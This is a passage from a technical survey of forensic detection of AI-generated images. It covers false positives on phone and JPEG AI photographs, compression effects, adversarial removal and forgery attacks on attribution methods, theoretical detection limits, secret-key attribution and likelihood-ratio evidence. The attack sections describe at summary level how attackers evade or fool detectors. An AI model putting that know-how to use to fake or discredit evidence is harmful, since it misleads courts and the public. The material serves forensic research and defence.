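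Faulty installation is unlikely to explain the results. When the team ran three of the detectors on the older benchmark for which their developers had published detailed results, 18 of the 25 scores came within 0.05 of the published ones. The selection of detectors is a more important limitation. It leaves out DDA and B-Free, which did much better than NPR-style methods in other recent comparisons, so the results do not show that every available detector would fail.

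### How the threshold changes the error rate

UnivFD flagged 0.2 per cent of the phone photographs at one threshold and 39.1 per cent of the same photographs at the other. Both thresholds sit at the equal error rate, the point where the share of authentic images the detector flags equals the share of fakes it misses. They differ only in the images used to find that point.

The older set contains about 3,400 authentic and ProGAN-generated pictures that the team had passed through a neural network imitating a camera's processing. UnivFD separates these almost perfectly, so its threshold can be far above the scores of most authentic pictures. Few phone photographs reach this threshold, but it also misses recent fakes and detected essentially none in the NTIRE pictures. A threshold low enough to catch recent fakes falls within the range of authentic photographs' scores, so many authentic photographs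 are flagged as well.

When the threshold came from newer images, the false-positive rate rose for eight detectors, fell for AEROBLADE and both versions of RIGID, and stayed the same for DIRE. An examiner therefore learns little from a published false-positive rate without knowing which images the developer used to set the threshold.

The rates in the last column, which run from 17 to 91 per cent, also overstate how much harder phone photographs are than other authentic pictures. A weak detector has a high equal error rate by definition. If the scores of real and fake pictures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to an equal error rate of about 43 per cent. UnivFD would then flag about 43 per cent of NTIRE's own authentic pictures, slightly more than the 39.1 per cent of phone photographs it flagged. For IAPL, the same estimate gives about 50 per cent of NTIRE's authentic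 pictures, well below the 89.3 per cent of phone photographs it flagged. Phone photographs thus seem to be harder than other authentic pictures for IAPL but not for UnivFD.

A careful examiner would not set the threshold at the equal error rate. A stricter threshold would flag fewer phone photographs, but these detectors would then catch few fakes, as their detection rate of at most 13.5 per cent on the NTIRE pictures shows.

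### Older and newer phones

If neural processing causes the false positives, phones that use more of it should produce more false positives. Von Stryk and Keuper tested this by sorting phone models into groups with no, light or heavy neural processing, based on the manufacturers' descriptions. Of the twelve detectors, only two flagged significantly more photographs from the heavy group than from the group with none. Four flagged significantly fewer, with the largest drops being 49 percentage points for Tiny-LaDeDa and 39 for AIDE. The other six showed no clear difference.

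Both detectors rely on fine detail, and their scores fell steadily with the phone's release year. The team suggests that newer phones remove noise that these detectors mistake for a sign of generation. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the phones' processing, because newer phones also have different sensors and resolutions, and a web collection contains pictures that people have resized or edited. Changes made to the files on the web are not the only cause of the false positives, because the detectors with high false-positive rates also flagged most of the pictures in three laboratory collections of camera pictures.

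Lighting made little difference for ten of the twelve detectors, whose false-positive rates varied by less than 8 points between bright and dark scenes. AIDE was the main exception, with a rate 24.6 points higher in very low light.

The data also contain almost no photographs from the phones that the argument concerns, current models whose networks may synthesise texture. Of the 675,816 photographs whose phone model had a known release year, only 212 came from phones released in 2021 or later. All the photographs in the heavy group came from models released between 2018 and 2020, which mainly merged frames and removed noise, so the comparison provides no evidence about current phones. Von Stryk and Keuper plan to photograph scenes with current phones and keep both the raw and the processed version of each picture, which would separate the effect of the processing from that of the scene.

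### Why JPEG AI resembles a generator

Compression can also put an authentic photograph through a neural decoder. JPEG AI, which became an international standard in February 2025, replaces the cosine transform of ordinary JPEG with an autoencoder. It first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, then halves the width and height of the colour channels. The encoder turns these channels into a numerical code, which the software rounds and packs into a file.

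Saving a photograph as JPEG AI leaves marks similar to those in images made by latent diffusion, because both use a decoder with upsampling steps to turn a code into pixels. Bergmann, Brand and Riess (2025), in *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*, show average spectra with a regular grid of peaks for JPEG AI photographs as well as for images from Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL.

As a result, detectors can mistake these photographs for generated images. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) compressed authentic pictures with the official JPEG AI software and found that stronger compression raised the detectors' fake scores. Ordinary JPEG had roughly the opposite effect. The localisers they tested also had trouble with edits after JPEG AI compression, missing altered regions and marking untouched ones. Cannas and colleagues suggest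 that adding JPEG AI pictures to the training data may help, but Bergmann and colleagues point out that many false positives remain.

### Three ways to recognise JPEG AI

If an examiner can show that a photograph was compressed with JPEG AI, the compression could explain its decoder trace without the picture having been generated or manipulated. Bergmann and colleagues propose three measurements for detecting this compression, each based on a known step in the format.

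The colour cue comes from the reduced colour resolution. Enlarging the colour channels again makes the fine detail in red, green and blue more alike. The method keeps only the fine detail in red, green and blue, written r, g and b, and takes the differences |r − g|, |g − b| and |r − b|. It then measures how strongly two of these differences correlate along each row of pixels. The correlations ranged from 0.1 to about 0.45 for uncompressed photographs and from 0.3 to about 0.65 for JPEG AI.

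This cue is not specific to JPEG AI. Ordinary JPEG, which usually reduces the colour resolution too, also raised the correlations, though less than strong JPEG AI compression did. When the team applied the colour conversion and reduced colour resolution to uncompressed pictures without running the neural network, the classifier's average accuracy fell from 78 to 66 per cent. A standard image classifier trained on pixels was more accurate than the best colour cue at four of the seven compression levels tested.

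Like AEROBLADE, the recompression cue relies on a picture changing less when it has already been through the same compression. The method compresses the suspect picture three more times and records how the file size and the distance from the previous version change.

The quantisation cue is the one that separates compressed photographs from generated images. JPEG AI rounds its code to whole steps, whereas latent diffusion passes its code to the decoder without rounding. The examiner cannot see the original code, so the method computes a new one with a neural encoder and compares each channel y of it with a rounded copy [y]:

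φ = ⟨y, [y]⟩ / (‖y‖ · ‖[y]‖).

A channel with the values 2.1, −1.1 and 3.0 rounds to 2, −1 and 3, which gives a φ of almost 1. A channel with 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 rounds to three zeros, in which case the method sets φ to 0. Strong compression leaves many channels with values near zero, which lowers the average φ. The average was 0.49 for the most strongly compressed photographs, compared with 0.84 for generated images.

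The table shows the accuracy of each cue in per cent, where guessing would give 50. Compression is in bits per pixel, and lower numbers mean stronger compression. At 0.25 bits per pixel, a 12-megapixel photograph takes about 375 kilobytes. For the recompression cue, the bits per pixel are those of the first compression, and the second was always at 0.75.

| Bits per pixel | Colour cue: JPEG AI or uncompressed | Recompression cue: once or twice | Quantisation cue: JPEG AI or Stable Diffusion XL |
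|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 85.6 | not tested | 98.5 |
| 0.12 | 82.9 | 92.0 | 98.2 |
| 0.25 | 81.1 | 87.9 | 97.7 |
| 0.50 | 78.5 | 72.5 | 95.9 |
| 0.75 | 76.1 | 54.8 | 91.7 |
| 1.0 | 74.6 | 51.8 | not tested |
| 2.0 | 71.0 | 51.1 | not tested |

The recompression cue works only if the first compression was stronger than the second, because a stronger second compression erases the traces of the first. In tests, the classifier also misclassified most pictures compressed only once, at 0.12 bits per pixel, as recompressed, so its accuracy on them was 46.5 per cent.

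The quantisation cue did nearly as well with some other diffusion models, reaching 98.0 per cent accuracy for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 95.0 for DALL·E 2 and 94.5 for Midjourney v5. It reached only 83.9 per cent for Firefly, and its 53.8 per cent for GLIDE was close to guessing. Later processing weakens the cue. Its accuracy on photographs compressed at 0.75 bits per pixel fell from 91.7 to 63.1 per cent after the team shrank the pictures to 70 per cent of their size, and to 80.5 per cent after ordinary JPEG compression at quality 70.

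None of the generated images in this test had been compressed with JPEG AI. Saving a generated image as JPEG AI rounds its code too, so the cue should give the same result as for a photograph saved in that format. The cue can show that a picture has been through JPEG AI, so the decoder trace is no longer evidence of generation, but it cannot show that the picture is authentic.

### What ordinary JPEG removes

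Ordinary JPEG removes traces by rounding small amplitudes to zero. Suppose a generator leaves faint vertical stripes in a flat area, so that the columns of an 8×8 block alternate between 100 and 101. The cosine transform represents these stripes mainly as one amplitude of about 3.6. At quality 90, the standard table divides that amplitude by 12, giving 0.3, which rounds to zero. The stripes' few smaller amplitudes also round to zero, so the decompressed block is flat.

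The stripes can partly survive in textured areas, where the scene already contributes to the same amplitude and adding 3.6 sometimes pushes the total up to the next step of the table. Averaging many compressed pictures could therefore reveal a pattern that is invisible in any one of them, but an examiner who has only one file can't do this.

A peak at a period of eight pixels in a JPEG file is not by itself evidence of a generator, because JPEG's own grid repeats every eight pixels. A 16-pixel pattern in the brightness channel, like those of Flux 1.1 Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5, should be more informative because JPEG's brightness blocks are only eight pixels wide. The colour channels are less useful because JPEG often stores them at half resolution, so each of their blocks spans 16 pixels of the finished picture.

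How much JPEG compression affects a detector depends on which features the detector relies on. In *CO-SPY*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested two detectors that look for fine pixel traces, NPR and LNP, on images from 22 generators. Their accuracy averaged 85 per cent on uncompressed files and dropped by about 17 per cent after compression at qualities between 75 and 95, which are typical of everyday files. Two detectors that rely more on a picture's content, UnivFD and Fusing, lost only about 2 per cent. But on the newest generators they were only about 50 per cent accurate even before compression, which left little room for a further drop.

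Cheng and colleagues made the pixel approach more robust by passing each picture through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and training a classifier on the difference between the picture and the autoencoder's copy. They also compressed the training pictures at random quality levels. On compressed test pictures, this detector was 17 to 37 per cent more accurate than LNP and NPR, so some traces evidently survive everyday compression.

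### Compression as a false explanation

Researchers can also blame compression for errors that have another cause. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined three detectors and tested the system on 1,000 photographs of faces and 1,000 faces from StyleGAN. It wrongly flagged 66 photographs and missed 40 generated faces. The misclassified files had a median size of 0.26 bytes per pixel, compared with 0.36 for the others, so the errors tended to fall on more strongly compressed pictures. This fits the idea that compression removes the traces the detectors need.

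However, the team found that the two halves of the collection had been compressed differently. In the files they checked, every photograph used one JPEG quantization table and every generated face used another, milder one. The photographs were therefore smaller files, with a median of 0.24 bytes per pixel against 0.43 for the generated faces. Photographs also made up more than half of the errors, so the misclassified files would tend to be smaller even if compression did not affect the detectors.

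The same confound affects the system's AUC of 0.990 on the faces, because the JPEG tables in the files are enough on their own to separate the two halves perfectly. On a second collection of 80 screenshots, the AUC was 0.41, with a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.55 that includes chance. The detectors may have failed because the screenshots were a new kind of picture or lacked the difference in compression that had helped before. Repeating the face test with both halves compressed in the same way would help to decide between these explanations. Singh and colleagues describe this experiment as requiring few resources but have not run it.

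### Resizing and sharing

Resizing can weaken a periodic pattern, but it also changes the pattern's period. Shrinking a picture to a fraction s of its width and height changes a period of P to s × P. At 75 per cent, a period of 8 pixels becomes 6, and the finer patterns that usually accompany it, with periods of 4, 2.67 and 2 pixels, become 3, 2 and 1.5. A period of 1.5 pixels is too fine for the pixel grid, so a good resizing filter removes that pattern. A poor filter lets it through, and aliasing turns it into a false pattern with a period of 3 pixels.

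Resizing changes the period of a repeating pattern, so a detector that looks for an eight-pixel pattern will miss most of the trace in a resized copy, even if the pattern is still strong. An examiner who knows the resizing factor can calculate the new period, but otherwise has to search many possible periods, which raises the chance of finding a peak by accident. Cropping is less of a problem for this test because it shifts the pattern without changing its period. Resizing also leaves its own interpolation pattern in both photographs and generated images.

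Messaging services often both resize and compress pictures. In tests by Vázquez-Padín and colleagues, WhatsApp's default mode reduced 12-megapixel iPhone portraits to 2 megapixels, about 41 per cent of the original width and height. An eight-pixel pattern would then repeat every 3.3 pixels, and finer patterns would be lost. Someone could use such a service deliberately to hide a generator's trace, but most people who forward a picture remove part of the trace without knowing.

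Apple's synthetic noise survived this treatment. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues sent 48 portraits through WhatsApp and could still distinguish all of them from 46 ordinary photographs sent the same way. Detection became less reliable only when they shrank the pictures to a quarter of their width and height and compressed them at JPEG quality 80. The pattern probably remains detectable because the examiner knows it pixel by pixel and can combine weak evidence from the whole blurred area. Other traces with a known reference pattern, such as the averaged residual of a particular generator, may also survive, but they are often much fainter, and this test included no generated images.

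## Attackers who know the detection method

Someone who knows how a detector works can deliberately remove the traces it uses, with far less damage to the picture than ordinary sharing, which removes them by accident. They can also add traces, so that a photograph tests as generated or a picture from one company's model seems to come from another's.

### Two goals and three levels of access

Yao and Juarez (2026), in *Smudged Fingerprints*, call an attacker's two goals removal and forgery. In both, the attacker alters an image so that it still looks the same to a viewer. Removal succeeds if the attribution method does not name the generator that made the image, and forgery succeeds if it names a generator the attacker chose in advance. An attacker can use removal to hide the use of a banned model, or forgery to blame a company whose model did not make the image.

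If a detector can only label an image "real" or "generated", the two goals are the same, because an image that loses one label gets the other. The direction of the error still matters, because an attacker can pass off a generated image as a photograph to plant false evidence, or make a photograph test as generated to discredit genuine evidence.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. An attacker with full (white-box) access has the method and its trained classifier, and can calculate how changing any pixel affects the result. An attacker with limited access knows only which generators the method tells apart. This attacker trains a substitute classifier on sample pictures from those generators and hopes that whatever fools the substitute also fools the real detector. An attacker with no information can only try ordinary edits such as blurring or compression. Yao and Juarez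 class the last two cases as black-box.

None of these attackers has access to the generator's inner workings, although the University of Edinburgh's announcement of the study describes full access as access to the generator. Full access to the detector is a realistic assumption in forensics, because researchers publish the code for many detection methods.

### Why a weak trace is fragile

In the earlier example, a generator adds a pattern of +0.5 or −0.5 grey levels to each pixel of a 256×256 image, under noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels. A detector can multiply each residual value by the sign of the pattern at that pixel and add up the 65,536 products. The pattern contributes 0.5 × 65,536 = 32,768 to the total, while the noise contributes only about 5 × √65,536 = 1,280 because its positive and negative products largely cancel.

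Changing every pixel by one level at random would hardly affect this detector, since these changes mostly cancel too and shift the total by only about 256. But an attacker who knows the pattern can subtract the whole 32,768 by changing half of the pixels by one level, always against the pattern's sign, with no visible difference. A method can therefore do well in tests with noise and compression and still fail against an attacker who knows the method.

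Trained networks combine evidence in more complicated ways, but they have the same weakness. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, compared a detector of generated images with an ordinary object classifier of the same architecture. The change needed to reduce the object classifier to chance was more than 16 times as large as the change needed for the detector. This would be expected if the detector relies on differences of about one level, since a dog or a car differs from its background by much more.

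Part of the fragility may come from the training data. When Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled the detector, they saw a regular pattern aligned with the 8×8 JPEG grid. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had learned a compression artefact from its training pictures.

### Early attacks

With full access to the detector, Carlini and Farid lowered its AUC from about 0.95 to 0.0005, so nearly every altered fake scored as more authentic than a photograph. Without access, they used a weaker detector of their own as a substitute and still lowered the AUC to 0.22. Under full access, the detection rate of Frank and colleagues' spectrum-based detector for ProGAN images also fell, from 99 per cent to zero.

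Making real photographs test as fake was harder than making fakes pass as real. Changing 1 per cent of the pixels by one level made half of the fakes pass, but getting half of the photographs flagged as fake required changes to nearly 7 per cent of their pixels.

An attacker may be able to get past a detector just by trying different images. Carlini and Farid point out that if a website's detector catches 90 per cent of fakes, someone who wants a false profile picture can keep uploading different faces until one passes, which takes ten attempts on average.

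In *Misleading Deep-Fake Detection with GAN Fingerprints* (2022), Wesselkamp, Rieck and colleagues removed GAN traces without querying the detector or modifying the GAN. According to Yao and Juarez, such attacks on the frequency spectrum cut the accuracy of Frank and colleagues' detector by 50 to 80 per cent. The pixel-exchange experiment also needed no knowledge of a particular detector, since restoring the original background defeated most detectors.

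### Fourteen methods and twelve generators

Each of these attacks targeted one or two detectors. Yao and Juarez tested 14 attribution methods on faces from 12 generators (six GANs, three VAEs and three diffusion models). They attacked only images that a method had attributed correctly, and they kept the changes too small to notice.

The percentages in the table are rounded. The accuracy column is for unaltered images, where guessing would give 8 per cent. The other columns show how often an attack succeeded. Where the team tried several attacks of one kind, the rate is for the most successful one.

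| What the method measures | Accuracy | Removal, full access | Removal, limited access | Removal, one simple edit | Forgery, full access | Forgery, limited access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of a trained image classifier | 98 | 100 | 78 | 49 | 100 | 6 |
| Cosine-transform statistics | 95 | 100 | 93 | 81 | 99 | 14 |
| Pixel pairs within each colour channel | 91 | 98 | 85 | 51 | 52 | 11 |
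| Frequency features learned by a network | 90 | 91 | 82 | 76 | 18 | 13 |
| Distance from real images, learned features | 88 | 84 | 56 | 35 | 10 | 7 |
| Pixel pairs across colour channels | 87 | 85 | 85 | 42 | 12 | 10 |
| Distance from real images, frequencies | 84 | 31 | 71 | 69 | 3 | 7 |
| Radial spectrum | 81 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 58 | 18 |
| Rate at which the spectrum falls | 79 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 26 | 26 |
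| Noise residuals | 67 | 100 | 10 | 14 | 98 | under 1 |
| Distance from real images, pixels | 64 | 91 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Correlations within the noise residual | 40 | 100 | 35 | 25 | 100 | 4 |
| Radial and angular spectra | 27 | 77 | 15 | 32 | 9 | 3 |
| Share of over- and under-exposed pixels | 24 | 59 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 2 |

With full access, removal succeeded on more than 80 per cent of images for 11 of the 14 methods. With limited access, it succeeded on more than half of images for nine methods. For six methods, a single mild edit, such as a slight resize, changed the method's answer for more than half of the images.

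Attacks on the method based on distances in the frequency domain succeeded 31 per cent of the time with full access to the detector and 71 per cent with limited access. The lower figure reflects a weak attack, since more access should not make a detector harder to fool. The attackers could not compute exact gradients through this method, so they used a trained approximation, which evidently fitted badly. The limited-access figures may be too high for a single picture, because an image counted as a success if any of several variants of the attack worked, and someone without the detector would not know which variant to publish.

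Forgery was harder because the altered image has to be attributed to one particular generator instead of any wrong one. Without full access, the highest success rate was 25.5 per cent. Random wrong attributions would match the chosen generator one time in 11, or 9 per cent. For eight of the 14 methods, the limited-access rate was below that, so there is little sign that the attacker controlled the result. With full access, forgery succeeded on at least 97 per cent of images for four methods, so an attacker could make an image appear to come from almost any candidate generator.

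Averaged over all methods, GAN traces were easier to remove but harder to forge than those of diffusion models and VAEs. Yao and Juarez suggest that a GAN's images may form a more isolated group, so a small change can easily move an image out of the group but seldom moves one in.

The study also doesn't show that removing the traces makes a fake pass as a photograph. All 12 possible answers were generators, so an image no longer attributed to StyleGAN2 may still be detected as generated. The faces were only 256×256 pixels, and none of the generators was a current text-to-image service.

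### Accuracy and robustness

Yao and Juarez see a tension between accuracy and robustness, and the table partly supports this. Limited-access removal succeeded on at least 56 per cent of images for the nine methods with an accuracy of 79 per cent or more, and on at most 35 per cent for the five less accurate ones. Among those nine, however, the more accurate methods were not more fragile. The most accurate lost 78 per cent of its attributions, while the least accurate lost nearly all of them.

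The tension may arise because the traces that best separate similar generators are fine details, which are easy to change. But a poor method can also look robust. One that answered "StyleGAN2" for every image would be right for one image in 12, and no attack would change its answer. The resistance of the three methods with accuracies of 40 per cent or less therefore deserves little credit.

The noise-residual method of Marra and colleagues and the pixel version of Song and colleagues' method were both right about two-thirds of the time and lost few attributions when attackers had limited access. Song and colleagues' method measures the difference between an image and the most similar real photograph. The attackers could change a pixel by at most about 6 of 255 grey levels, which is probably small compared with the difference between two faces, so the image stayed in the same group as others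 from its generator.

Yao and Juarez suggest that the structured residuals used by the residual method are hard to erase completely without access to the detector. The attackers had trained their substitute classifier on whole pictures, and a change that fools such a classifier may not alter the residual in a way that also fools the detector.

Both methods failed when attackers had full access, with removal rates of 100 and 91 per cent, so their traces can be manipulated. The attackers' substitute was just a poor approximation of these methods, and one built around noise residuals might work better.

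### A limit for every detector

However good a detector is, it cannot separate real from generated images better than the images themselves differ. Let P(x) be the probability that a real image is exactly x, and Q(x) the same probability for a generated one. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible images. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If half of the images are real, the best possible detector answers "real" whenever P(x) is larger and "generated" otherwise, so it is right with probability ½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, and P and Q each sum to 1. The best possible accuracy is therefore

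½ + TV/2.

Suppose an examiner can tell only whether a trace is absent, weak or strong. Among real images, 70 per cent have no trace, 20 per cent a weak one and 10 per cent a strong one. Among generated images, the figures are 20, 30 and 50 per cent. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then ½ (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.5, and the best possible accuracy is 75 per cent. The examiner reaches it by calling an image real only if it has no trace, which is right for 70 per cent of real images and 80 per cent of generated ones.

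In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, Yao (2026) extends the limit to altered images. In the example, suppose an invisible edit can weaken a trace by one step, from strong to weak or from weak to absent. The attacker can then raise the share of generated images without a trace from 20 to 50 per cent. The examiner's rule is still right for 70 per cent of real images but for only 50 per cent of generated ones, so its accuracy is 60 per cent. No other rule can guarantee more, because the attacker can at best reduce the TV to 0.2, for example by leaving traces absent in 50 per cent of generated images, weak in 40 per cent and strong in 10 per cent.

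Yao proves that, in general, the best margin any detector can guarantee equals the smallest total variation distance the attacker can reach with the permitted edits. This margin depends only on the images and the edits, so using a larger network or keeping the network secret cannot raise it.

Nobody knows the value for real pictures, because calculating it means summing over every possible image. Yao checked the formula on artificial images of six black or white pixels, of which there are only 64. The theorem therefore shows that a limit exists, but not how close today's detectors are to it.

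### Noise tolerance and accuracy

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, prove a different limit, which links a detector's AUC to the amount of noise it tolerates. Their detector turns an image into a list of features and bases its decision on them. It counts as robust at noise level σ if random noise of that size, added to the features, leaves the decision unchanged with a probability of at least 1 − α. The second ingredient is the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance by which the features of real images would have to move to become distributed like those of fakes. For noise that follows a bell curve, they prove that

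AUC ≤ (ψ − ψ²/2) / (1 − α) + (1 + 2α − 2α²) / (2 − 2α),

where ψ is the probability that a normally distributed number lies within W/2σ standard deviations of its mean. With α at 1 per cent and σ equal to W, ψ is 0.383 and the AUC can be at most 0.83. If the detector has to tolerate twice as much noise, the maximum falls to 0.69. If it has to tolerate only a quarter as much, the formula gives a value above 1 and rules nothing out.

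Strong noise makes the features of real and fake images overlap, so a detector whose output stays the same despite the noise cannot also separate the two groups well.

The theorem assumes random noise in the features, whereas an attacker makes deliberate changes to pixels. W also depends on which features the detector uses, so better features could raise the limit. And a detector can keep a high AUC by tolerating little noise. Saberi and colleagues trained face-swap detectors to tolerate different amounts of noise, and the more tolerant ones had lower AUCs. This agrees with the theorem but hardly tests the formula, since training on noisier features makes most classification tasks harder.

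### Why better generators can still leave traces

As generators improve, their images should become more like photographs in both senses of distance. But a detector can combine weak evidence from many parts of a picture. Suppose it classifies a single patch correctly 51 per cent of the time, and a picture has 10,000 patches. If the patches were independent, it would classify about 5,100 of them correctly, with a standard deviation of 50. A majority vote would be wrong for about 2.3 per cent of pictures.

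Patches in real images are not independent, so the gain is smaller, but there is still a gain. *Limits of Deepfake Detection* treats detection as a statistical test and concludes that the error falls exponentially with image resolution, although a more accurate GAN makes detection harder. A generator can therefore produce images that look real to every viewer and still differ measurably from camera images. Developers have little reason to remove differences that nobody sees, such as aliasing in still images.

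If a detector can find a trace only by adding up thousands of tiny contributions, however, an attacker can remove it with thousands of tiny changes to the image.

### Retraining and combining detectors

The most obvious defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own detector and add the altered images to its training set. Carlini and Farid doubted that it would help much, because it gives only limited protection even in ordinary image classification.

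Yao's results confirm this for one detector, which sorts images into photographs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Ordinary retraining raised its accuracy from 51.7 to 86.9 per cent, and adversarial retraining to 82.1 per cent. With changes of at most two grey levels, attacks on the adversarially trained version succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in every direction tested. With changes of up to eight levels, attacks always succeeded against all three versions. The original version gave altered photographs a higher average "generated" score (0.74) than it gave actual AI pictures (0.68).

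Combining detectors of different designs looks more promising, because a single substitute may not imitate all of them well. Yao used a substitute based on CLIP features to attack a detector that works directly on pixels. Of the 117 fakes that the detector had caught before the attack, it missed 45 after they were altered and still caught the other 62 per cent. It wrongly flagged none of 122 altered photographs.

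That test involved only one detector, however, and an attacker who knows which detectors an examiner combines can build a substitute for each. If the examiner flags an image when either of two detectors does, detectors with false-positive rates of 5 per cent each can together wrongly flag up to 10 per cent of photographs. If the examiner flags an image only when both do, the attacker needs to evade only one.

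Yao and Juarez also recommend adding watermarks, hidden signals that a generator embeds on purpose. Watermarks provide separate evidence, but attackers can defeat them too. Saberi and colleagues lowered the detection AUC for several faint watermarks to below 0.65 and for a stronger one, Tree-Ring, to 0.14. They also made ordinary photographs test as watermarked.

### Keeping the test secret

Some of these attacks work because the detector reveals too much. Yao shows that an attacker can reconstruct an online service's classifier, and then attack the copy, if the service returns exact scores and uses publicly available features. When the two detectors Yao trained returned only "yes" or "no", attacks on them still succeeded every time. Letting detectors also decline to answer cut the success rate to zero for these two and to 9 per cent for an existing detector. Yao warns that a better attack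 might still succeed.

A secret protects a detector only while attackers can query it just a few times. Suppose any fixed attack would work against a share ρ of all possible secrets. After q yes-or-no answers from the detector, an attacker's chance of success is at most 2^q × ρ. If ρ is one in a billion, the chance is at most about 0.1 per cent after 20 answers, but after 30 the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the attacker's chance of success.

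Yao and Juarez (2025), in *SPRINT*, build attribution around such a secret. Anyone may know how their method works, but the examiner holds a secret key. For each candidate generator j, the key selects a set S of 32 colour values among the 196,608 in a 256×256 picture. The examiner then trains a network R on that generator's images to predict these 32 values from the picture. For a questioned image x, the error is

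e(x) = (1/32) Σ (R(x)ₛ − xₛ)², summed over the positions s in S,

and the method names the generator whose network has the smallest error. A network trained on one generator learns how that generator's pixels depend on one another, so it predicts less well on images from elsewhere.

An attacker without the key does not know which values matter. A guessed set of 32 positions would share an average of only 0.005 positions with the real set (32 × 32 / 196,608), so a substitute model trained on the guessed set would solve a different problem.

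On the same 12 generators, SPRINT was 99.17 per cent accurate. Attackers who trained substitutes with guessed keys succeeded at removal on 0.54 per cent of images and at forgery on 0.10 per cent. On six closely related versions of StyleGAN2, accuracy was 98.83 per cent and both attack rates were below 1 per cent. The classifier-based method at the top of the earlier table was almost as accurate on the 12 generators, but full-access attacks defeated its attributions nearly every time.

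That comparison favours SPRINT, because attackers with full access to the other method knew everything about it, while nobody gave the attackers SPRINT's key. A fairer comparison uses attackers who trained their substitute on pictures alone. They still changed the fewest attributions for SPRINT, 1.0 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for the most resistant public method and 89.8 per cent for the classifier. That public method was only 64 per cent accurate.

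The tests covered only faces, and the attackers could not submit images to the detector and learn from its results. SPRINT also needs many sample images from every candidate generator, so it is better suited to identifying which of a few candidate models made a picture than to tracing a picture of unknown origin.

### If the secret comes out

Yao and Juarez measured what happens when attackers learn some of the secret positions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

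| Positions revealed | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 32 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 of 32 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 16 of 32 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| 24 of 32 | 28.6 | 5.5 |
| 32 of 32 | 68.9 | 36.9 |

A small leak does little harm, but a full one leaves SPRINT open to both kinds of attack. The last row probably understates the harm of a complete leak, because the attackers learned the positions but still had to train their own networks. Someone who also had the examiner's networks could attack the detector directly.

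A court could force such a leak. A defendant has good reason to want another expert to repeat the test, and that expert would need both the positions and the networks. Disclosure does not weaken the test for the picture already in evidence as long as the court has an unaltered copy, because the attacker can no longer change it. Carlini and Farid point out that a forger has the advantage in the first hours after publication, but an examiner who returns to the picture months or years later can use methods that the forger did not know about.

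Disclosing the key weakens the test for later pictures. An examiner could choose a new key for each case, but would then have to train a new network for every candidate generator. SPRINT derives a separate key for each generator from one master key, so the examiner could also reveal one generator's key and keep the others secret.

If the key is secret, an examiner could try different keys until the result points to the desired generator. To prevent this, the examiner would have to choose the key before seeing the picture and deposit a sealed copy with the court.

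## How much weight a detected trace can bear as evidence

A test can be safe from attackers and still give weak evidence, because authentic photographs sometimes produce the same result as generated images. Forensic scientists express the weight of a result as a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses:

LR = P(result | generated) / P(result | authentic)

When a detector flags an image, the likelihood ratio is the detector's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. A ratio of 1 means that the flag carries no information. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more strongly the flag supports the conclusion that the image was generated.

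In the LAION-Mobile study by von Stryk and Keuper, the best detector at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, IAPL, caught only 13.5 per cent of the fakes. The likelihood ratio of a flag is therefore 13.5/5, or 2.7. Both rates come from the recent NTIRE 2026 images, not from the phone photographs.

Converting this ratio into a probability requires a prior, which is the probability, before the test, that an image is generated. Suppose 1 per cent of the images are generated, so the odds are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies the odds by 2.7, giving 2.7 to 99, or a probability of about 2.7 per cent. Out of 10,000 images, the detector flags about 14 of the 100 generated ones and 495 of the 9,900 authentic ones, so about 97 per cent of the flagged images are authentic.

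The table compares three more detectors from the same study. It also includes AEROBLADE's original laboratory test on images from the generator it detected least well. The false-positive rate is 5 per cent in every row.

| Detector and test images | Generated images flagged (%) | Ratio after a flag | Ratio after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEROBLADE, laboratory | 96.0 | 19.2 | 0.04 |
| IAPL, NTIRE 2026 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 0.91 |
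| UnivFD, NTIRE 2026 | 10.3 | 2.1 | 0.94 |
| AEROBLADE, NTIRE 2026 | 6.8 | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| CNNDetection, NTIRE 2026 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 1.02 |

If the disputed image resembled those in the NTIRE set, an examiner who relied on the laboratory test would overstate the weight of an AEROBLADE flag by a factor of about 14. A CNNDetection flag on such an image would be slight evidence that the image is authentic.

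Even the laboratory result raises a prior probability of 1 per cent to only about 16 per cent. A detector that flags 5 per cent of authentic images has a likelihood ratio of at most 20, even if it catches every fake. Stronger evidence requires a lower false-positive rate, and showing that the rate is low takes many photographs. If a detector flags none of n authentic images, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95 per cent confidence). The test for Apple's portrait-mode noise gave no false alarms on 9,677 photographs, so its ratio is probably above 3,000 and a positive result is strong evidence, but only that the phone applied portrait mode.

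The likelihood ratio also depends on what counts as authentic. DDA, the detector trained on photographs and their autoencoder copies, flagged 97.9 per cent of inpainted photographs and, judging by its published accuracy, 2.7 per cent of untouched ones, a ratio of about 36. But it also flagged 94 per cent of photographs that had only been through an autoencoder. If the dispute is whether someone inpainted the picture or only passed it through an autoencoder, the ratio for the same flag is about 1.04.

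The examiner should leave the prior probability of fabrication to the court, which hears the rest of the evidence. If that evidence puts the probability at 50 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 2.7 raises it to 73 per cent.

### Why a score is not a probability

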